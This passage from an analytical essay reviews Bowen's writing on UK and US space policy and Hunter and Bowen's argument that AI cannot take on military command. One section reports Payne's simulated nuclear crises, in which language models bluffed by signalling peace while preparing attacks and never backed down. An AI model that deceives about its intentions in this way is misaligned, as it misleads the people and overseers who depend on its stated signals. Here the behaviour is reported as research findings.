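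The government's defence investment plan, more than a year late, gave space £3.2 billion up to 2030. In *New UK defence plan fails to deliver on space*, Bowen and Mackie (2026) called the plan's treatment of space a list without priorities. The government cancelled part of the next Skynet communications system without saying what would replace it, and set aside £880 million for surveillance and protecting satellites without explaining how this related to an existing £970 million surveillance programme.

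Skynet receives £2.3 billion of the £3.2 billion, so "without priorities" isn't quite right. The government has made a choice but failed to explain it. The UK Defence Journal's *The lesson from Ukraine the defence plan left out* viewed the funding more favourably, calculating that annual spending would rise from the previous baseline of roughly £6.4 billion over ten years. It interpreted the Skynet cancellation as a move from one expensive system to a mixture of owned and outside services. A separate space strategy supplies some of the missing detail. The Next Web's *UK space strategy puts £7.8bn behind defence, satellites and ESA to 2030* describes an annex that lists each programme's budget and the body in charge.

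Bowen has been more positive about the Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability, a three-country network planned to include a site in Wales. Britain's existing radar at Fylingdales is mainly for missile warning, whereas France has had a dedicated military space radar since 2005. In *Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC)*, Bowen and Osborn wanted the government to add analysts, teach the people who read the data some politics, and share suitable data with allies and other countries. They also wanted Britain to keep pressing at the United Nations for rules on close approaches between satellites, which in a crisis could look like the opening attack of a war.

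The network is advancing faster abroad than in Wales. Chomsky's *U.S. Space Force accelerates deployment of deep space radar network* reports that US Space Command approved it for early use in September 2025. A year later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARC* reported that the Space Force had chosen a preferred site in north Texas and was aiming for operations in 2030. The Ministry of Defence consulted the public on the Welsh site in February and March 2026, and its *Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC)* still describes the site as a proposal.

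### Trump's return

After the American election of November 2024, Bowen and the space lawyer P. J. Blount wrote *Donald Trump's approach to US space policy could throw up some surprises* (2024), in which they expected more continuity than the headlines suggested. Trump's first administration had created the Space Force, but this mostly rearranged organisations and did not fundamentally change what American forces could do in orbit. NASA's growing use of private companies, often credited to Trump, went back to the Obama administration.

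They were more worried about diplomacy. In 2022 the United States had promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and many other states had joined it. Withdrawing that promise could stall United Nations talks on responsible behaviour and revive a decades-old deadlock over a Russian and Chinese draft treaty. They thought Trump was unlikely to leave the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, because the Artemis Accords, the principles behind America's Moon programme, reinforce that treaty. They were also unsure how much influence Elon Musk would have, since the White House council that coordinates space policy might get in his way.

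The forecast did not mention Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit. Bowen has since described it as a reincarnation of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme of the 1980s. Golden Dome does descend from that programme, but anyone arguing for continuity can explain almost any surprise by pointing to a precedent. If the United States puts the interceptors in orbit, that will be much more than a reorganisation.

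### One Space Age instead of three

Bowen argued at length for continuity in *The perils of periodising astropolitics*, which the European Journal of International Security published in 2026. The paper criticises a popular division of the history of space into three ages. In this scheme, two superpowers dominated until 1991, more countries and private companies then arrived, and since about 2020 China and Russia have ended a long period in which satellites were safe from attack. Bowen thinks each part is wrong, or at least true mainly from an American point of view, and proposes a single "Global Space Age" running from 1957.

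France, Japan, China, Britain and India had launched their own satellites by 1980. Since 1991 only Iran, North Korea and South Korea have joined the states with significant launch programmes. Many more countries now own satellites, but they usually depend on a few others to launch them. Bowen calls those few "space system builders", meaning governments that can bring agencies, companies and money together to build the large networks everyone else uses. The United States, China, Russia, Europe, India and Japan qualify.

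Bowen examines who funds the commercial space industry. The American government provided $3.8 billion of the $4.9 billion that SpaceX earned in 2024 from the profitable parts of its launch business. That figure covers only launches and excludes subscriptions to Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, where one would look for private demand. Bowen concedes that nobody can fully account for the industry's revenue. The safer conclusion is therefore that the state is still a source of that revenue, and the article doesn't establish how much private demand has grown.

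The evidence is strongest against the idea that space was once safe. The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon eighteen times between 1963 and 1982, and the United States tested missiles against satellites thirty-five times between 1963 and 2008. David Lupton, an American writer on space doctrine, declared in the 1980s that the idea of space as a sanctuary was dead. Bowen suspects that repeating this claim helps people who want new weapons. Yet the old tests did not make war inevitable, and some of the weapons fell out of use.

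The article also explains how old military purposes persist, which *Original Sin* did not. New infrastructure grows out of what already exists. Europe's first navigation satellites only improved GPS signals, and Galileo came later. Japan and India are still at the earlier stage and depend on GPS, which American planners designed in the 1970s with nuclear war in mind. A useful network is also worth attacking, so it creates new dangers along with its benefits. This explanation doesn't rely on the idea of original sin, and it gives more weight to the technology itself than Bowen's earlier work did. Bowen now argues that people choose what to build but must work with what their predecessors built.

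*Original Sin* also revises some of Bowen's own vocabulary. Bowen's 2018 article on the Royal Air Force's space doctrine had "a Second Space Age" in its subtitle. By 2019 Bowen was already complaining, in a first column for SpaceWatch.Global, that phrases such as "space race" hide the differences in countries' satellites and in how they use them.

The six system builders are very unequal. In 2024 the United States launched 169 rockets into orbit and China 68, while Europe and India managed five each. Bowen argues that such counts mislead, because Starlink has thousands of satellites but provides one kind of service, while Galileo needs only about thirty to free Europe from dependence on GPS. That is a good reason to keep Europe on the list, but Bowen also accepts that the launch and satellite figures may indicate a new duopoly, in which case 2026 would resemble the First Space Age more than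 the article's title suggests.

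## The 2023 article on AI and military command

Bowen came to AI through work on nuclear weapons, which rely on satellites to warn of attacks and relay orders. In 2020 Bowen worked on nuclear policy at Leicester with Andrew Futter, who studies how new technology affects deterrence. Bowen then joined Futter's Third Nuclear Age project, which studies how missile defences, precise conventional weapons, AI and other non-nuclear technologies affect the nuclear balance.

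In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) thank Brian Weeden, an American space security specialist, for introducing them to Erik Larson's *The Myth of AI* and so "unwittingly providing the initial spark" for the article. Larson, a computer scientist, argues that people constantly make a kind of guess that nobody knows how to program. Cameron Hunter, the first author, was then a research associate in nuclear politics at Leicester. The European Research Council funded the work.

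The *Journal of Strategic Studies* received the manuscript on 3 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it online on 7 August 2023. Hunter and Bowen had time to take the new systems into account, and still used the word "never" in the title. The final version cites a Palantir product that gives commanders a language model to consult, and a July 2023 paper on what happens to generative models trained on their own output.

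That title parodies the Major-General's song in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Pirates of Penzance*. The singer knows many facts about history, mathematics and science but admits he knows almost nothing about modern war.

### The argument from two kinds of inference

The core of the case is short:

1. Command decisions need abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.
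2. Machine learning works by induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to a general pattern or to the next case.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can stand in for the other.

Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data or computing power will not make AI very useful in command. They apply this conclusion to tactics as well as strategy, and they are nearly as doubtful about AI that assists a commander as about AI that replaces one.

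Suppose a brigade is defending a river with two crossings. The enemy has brought bridging equipment up to a river at dusk twenty times this year, and nineteen of those times it crossed there the next morning. Tonight a drone photographs bridging equipment at the northern crossing. Reasoning by induction, the brigade would expect an attack in the north with about 95% confidence.

The brigade's commander notices in the same photographs that the trucks have no camouflage nets. These crews usually hide well. They may be new or out of nets, or they may want the drone to see them because the real attack will come in the south. If it's a trick, engineers should be hiding in the woods near the southern crossing, so the commander sends a patrol to look. The guess about the trick is abduction. It may be wrong, but it gives the commander something to check that the nineteen earlier crossings did not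 suggest.

The example also shows why Hunter and Bowen think more data won't help. An enemy who knows about the pattern can exploit it, and another hundred ordinary crossings would only make the defenders more confident about the north. The commander here needs what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil* in *On War*, the ability to see quickly a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long study. Clausewitz added that a commander needs the resolve to act on it while doubts remain.

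### Does learning by induction limit a machine to induction?

Induction has its dangers. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old joke in which officials feed everything they know about the Vietnam War into a computer, ask when they will win, and go home for the weekend. On Monday they find a card that reads "You won in 1965." The joke is as much about officials with bad numbers as about computers, and people can trust a pattern too far without a machine.

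The second premise is the weakest. *Learning How to Learn*, an article on the theory of machine learning, objects to treating the whole field as a form of statistical inference, and argues that theories of learning should include abduction because it accounts for how new concepts arise. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that induction from many cases is itself a kind of inference to the best explanation. If Harman is right, the line between induction and abduction is much less sharp than Hunter and Bowen's argument requires.

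The river example raises another problem, which doesn't depend on any published critic. A current language model that is given the drone report, told about the missing nets and asked what could explain them can list a decoy among the possibilities. How a system learned doesn't settle what it can do. The model may only have absorbed stories about decoys, such as the dummy equipment that helped persuade the Germans in 1944 to expect a landing at Calais, but an officer who suspects a decoy has probably read the same stories. These models perform abduction if it means producing a hypothesis that explains a surprise. If Hunter and Bowen mean something that happens only in a human mind, they need to explain what it is and why it leads to better decisions.

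A case from biology is harder to attribute to old stories. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out why the same virus-like pieces of DNA turn up in many different species of bacteria. In early 2025 they reported that they had asked Google's "AI co-scientist" the same question before publishing their answer. Within two days, its top suggestion was the explanation they had reached in the laboratory, that these pieces of DNA borrow tails from different viruses and so get into different bacteria. The team's earlier papers contained some of the clues, but the system still got from a puzzling fact to an explanation that experiments supported.

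This doesn't show that AI would be good at war. A biologist has time to test a hypothesis, but a commander may get only one chance to check a guess, against an enemy who is trying to mislead. The lack of reliable evidence and feedback is a good reason to distrust an AI general, but it applies to human generals as well.

Hunter and Bowen could answer that their argument concerns "narrow AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks. In a note they place general AI in science fiction and, following Larson, add that "there is no known program of research that could lead to it". That claim has held up poorly, because developers now sell models that write software, answer legal questions and play strategy games without separate training for each, and armed forces are trying them out. The second premise is doubtful if the argument covers these models, and "never" is too strong if it doesn't.

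### Chess, Go and Magic: The Gathering

War differs from chess and Go, the games that optimists about military AI often cite. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. In both games, the players see the whole board, the rules stay the same, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In war, an army may not know where the enemy is, and a government may change its goals halfway through.

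Hunter and Bowen also cite a human victory at Go. In early 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in fourteen games out of fifteen by slowly encircling its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a tactic that a strong human player would have spotted. This shows that a program can play superbly and still lack something that looks like basic understanding. But Pelrine learned the tactic from another program, which had found it by playing over a million games in search of weaknesses.

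Hunter and Bowen are more persuasive on the AlphaDogfight trials. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated combat, and enthusiasts took this as a sign of things to come. Hunter and Bowen cite the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who point out that the AI had become so used to complicated opponents that a simpler one fooled it. They don't reject every game as evidence. They note that many manual wargames go beyond battles and carefully simulate friction, and they accuse the optimists of picking the games that suit them.

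Part of the argument draws on the card game Magic: The Gathering. In 2019 Alex Churchill and two colleagues showed how to arrange a game of Magic so that the cards carry out a computation. Creatures on the table act as the symbols in a computer's memory, and the rules force every move. One player wins if the computation stops; otherwise the game never ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible computation, whether it will stop. Therefore no procedure can determine, for every possible position in Magic, who will win. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

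Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest obstacle they identify for AI. They complain that the strategist Kenneth Payne mentions Turing's work in his book *I, Warbot* without explaining how AI would overcome undecidability. War has far looser rules than Magic, so a method that always finds the winning move in war seems impossible.

But nobody needs the method that Turing's result rules out, a procedure that is right in every case. People win Magic tournaments without one. The result also applies to human commanders, unless human brains can do something that no computer can, and a card game doesn't show that they can. An AI general would only have to make better decisions than a human one. The Magic argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to solve war as programmers solved draughts, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI could be useful.

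### Kitsch and the clean battle

Kitsch is art that imitates the look of something serious but leaves out whatever is difficult or unpleasant. Hunter and Bowen apply the word to visions of war in which machines see everything and decide instantly. They cite, among other cases, the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American tanks destroyed an Iraqi force in the desert in February 1991. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation, using the memories of soldiers who had fought in it. The simulation was impressive, but it reproduced a one-sided victory in open country against an enemy who could do little to fight back. A planner who learned about war mainly from 73 Easting would conclude that better sensors decide wars, which they did not in Afghanistan.

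According to the July 2023 paper on generative models, models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse or less varied. This is relevant to military AI because real wars are rare and badly recorded, so developers will be tempted to train systems on simulated ones. A system could then become very good at fighting wars that resemble its simulator, but not wars that differ from it. This danger does not depend on one's view of abduction.

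### Optimists and near allies

Hunter and Bowen direct their criticism at governments as well as scholars, citing the American defence AI strategy of 2018 and the British one of 2022. The scholars they criticise include Keith Dear, who wrote about AI and decision-making in the *RUSI Journal* in 2019, and Payne, whom they accuse of describing war as "less bounded" in one place and unbounded in another. Their criticism fits Payne awkwardly, because *I, Warbot* also argued that machines lack the bodies and emotions that shape human judgement about war.

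Goldfarb and Lindsay's view is closer to Hunter and Bowen's. In a 2022 article they treated AI as a way to produce predictions easily. When predictions are easy to produce, good data and human judgement about what to aim for become more valuable, so AI makes people more important in war. They think AI can take on more work wherever an armed force has reliable data and a clear goal. Hunter and Bowen rule out this gradual expansion into command because they think AI can't do the kind of reasoning command requires. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is easier to defend because it explains why AI is better at scheduling lorries than at planning a campaign, and it would still hold if a model turned out to be capable of abduction.

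James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, comes closest to Hunter and Bowen's wording. He thinks military decisions need much more than plentiful data and "inductive machine logic". Even so, they list him among writers who refer favourably to John Boyd, the American fighter pilot who taught that victory goes to whoever observes, decides and acts faster. Speed appeals to advocates of military AI. In the river example, a faster decision would have sent the brigade north sooner.

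### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne has since tested language models directly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, stated its confidence in that forecast, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

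Eighteen of the games set different models against each other. Claude won eight of its twelve, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. Claude won all of its open-ended games but only two of the six with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins in open-ended games to 75% in timed ones. With so few games, these results are weak evidence of which model is the better strategist, but they suggest that a small change in the setting can make a cautious adviser aggressive.

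The models bluffed, signalling peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Payne calls this spontaneous, although requiring a separate signal and action comes close to inviting it. No model ever accommodated the other side or withdrew, even when losing badly; at most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

Hunter and Bowen's case against games applies to much of Payne's design. Payne wrote the list of options, so no model had to produce a move that wasn't on it. Every game produced a winner, which nuclear crises seldom do. There were no tired troops or disobedient subordinates, and the opponent was always another language model. Payne did build in some friction by having the program occasionally replace a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the affected side was told that this was an accident.

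The reasoning is harder for Hunter and Bowen to dismiss. One model identified a mismatch between its opponent's signals and actions, listed "deliberate deception or poor impulse control" as possible explanations, and then assumed deception. Choosing between explanations for a puzzling fact is abduction, though this choice may not have been wise. Payne's results are evidence against the claim that these models cannot reason as commanders do, but they also give new reasons not to put the models in command.

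*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for software that drafts military plans, treats simulated crises as evidence that language models can reason strategically, and expects them to play an important part in planning. Hunter and Bowen warned about this step from game to war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that nobody has any data on how to fight a nuclear war, so such simulations can't be checked against a real record. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a more modest use, having AI map many ways a crisis could escalate without asking it to predict which one will happen. Such a list might help a commander who had overlooked a possibility, such as the decoy at the river.

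### AI in command staffs

Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the US Army War College, have drawn lessons about AI from many wargames. They told the college's War Room podcast that AI is good at control, meaning handling data and speeding up the staff's work, but cannot master the art of command. They also worry that it will rush people into decisions that make sense in the battle but do harm in the war. A 2025 article in War Room argued instead that because the brain is "made of meat", researchers should assume that human intuition has no built-in advantage over AI. This is a reasonable starting assumption for research, but it gives a commander no reason to trust today's systems.

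Trust is difficult when a system's output is hard to check. If a program labels a vehicle as a tank, somebody can in principle go and look, and retrain the program if it was wrong. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* contrasts this with language models that help plan operations, whose output is much harder to check. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a bad plan may succeed because the enemy blundered. Human plans have the same problem, but an officer can at least question the colleague who wrote one. Even a War on the Rocks article in favor of using advanced AI to shape American strategy acknowledges that the AI's most decisive advice may often be impossible for people to understand.

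Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI spreads the thinking in a headquarters across people and machines rather than simply speeding up the old process. This creates a problem that the debate over replacing commanders tends to miss. If software had sorted the drone photographs at the river and passed on only a count of the bridging trucks, a human commander would still have made the decision, but without seeing the puzzling absence of nets.

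Bowen has not softened the 2023 position in public. Faculti's interview *Artificial Intelligence, command decisions, and kitsch visions of war* (July 2024) repeats word for word the article's claim that the optimists are "dangerously wrong". In Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* (May 2025), Hunter and Bowen discussed Palantir, Anduril and Israel's use of AI to pick targets. The topics included "the very real military uses of AI", so they don't object to all of them. Another topic was the claim that "targeting things is a command decision". If so, armed forces have already handed part of command to machines, and investigators can examine the strikes to find out how well the machines do it.
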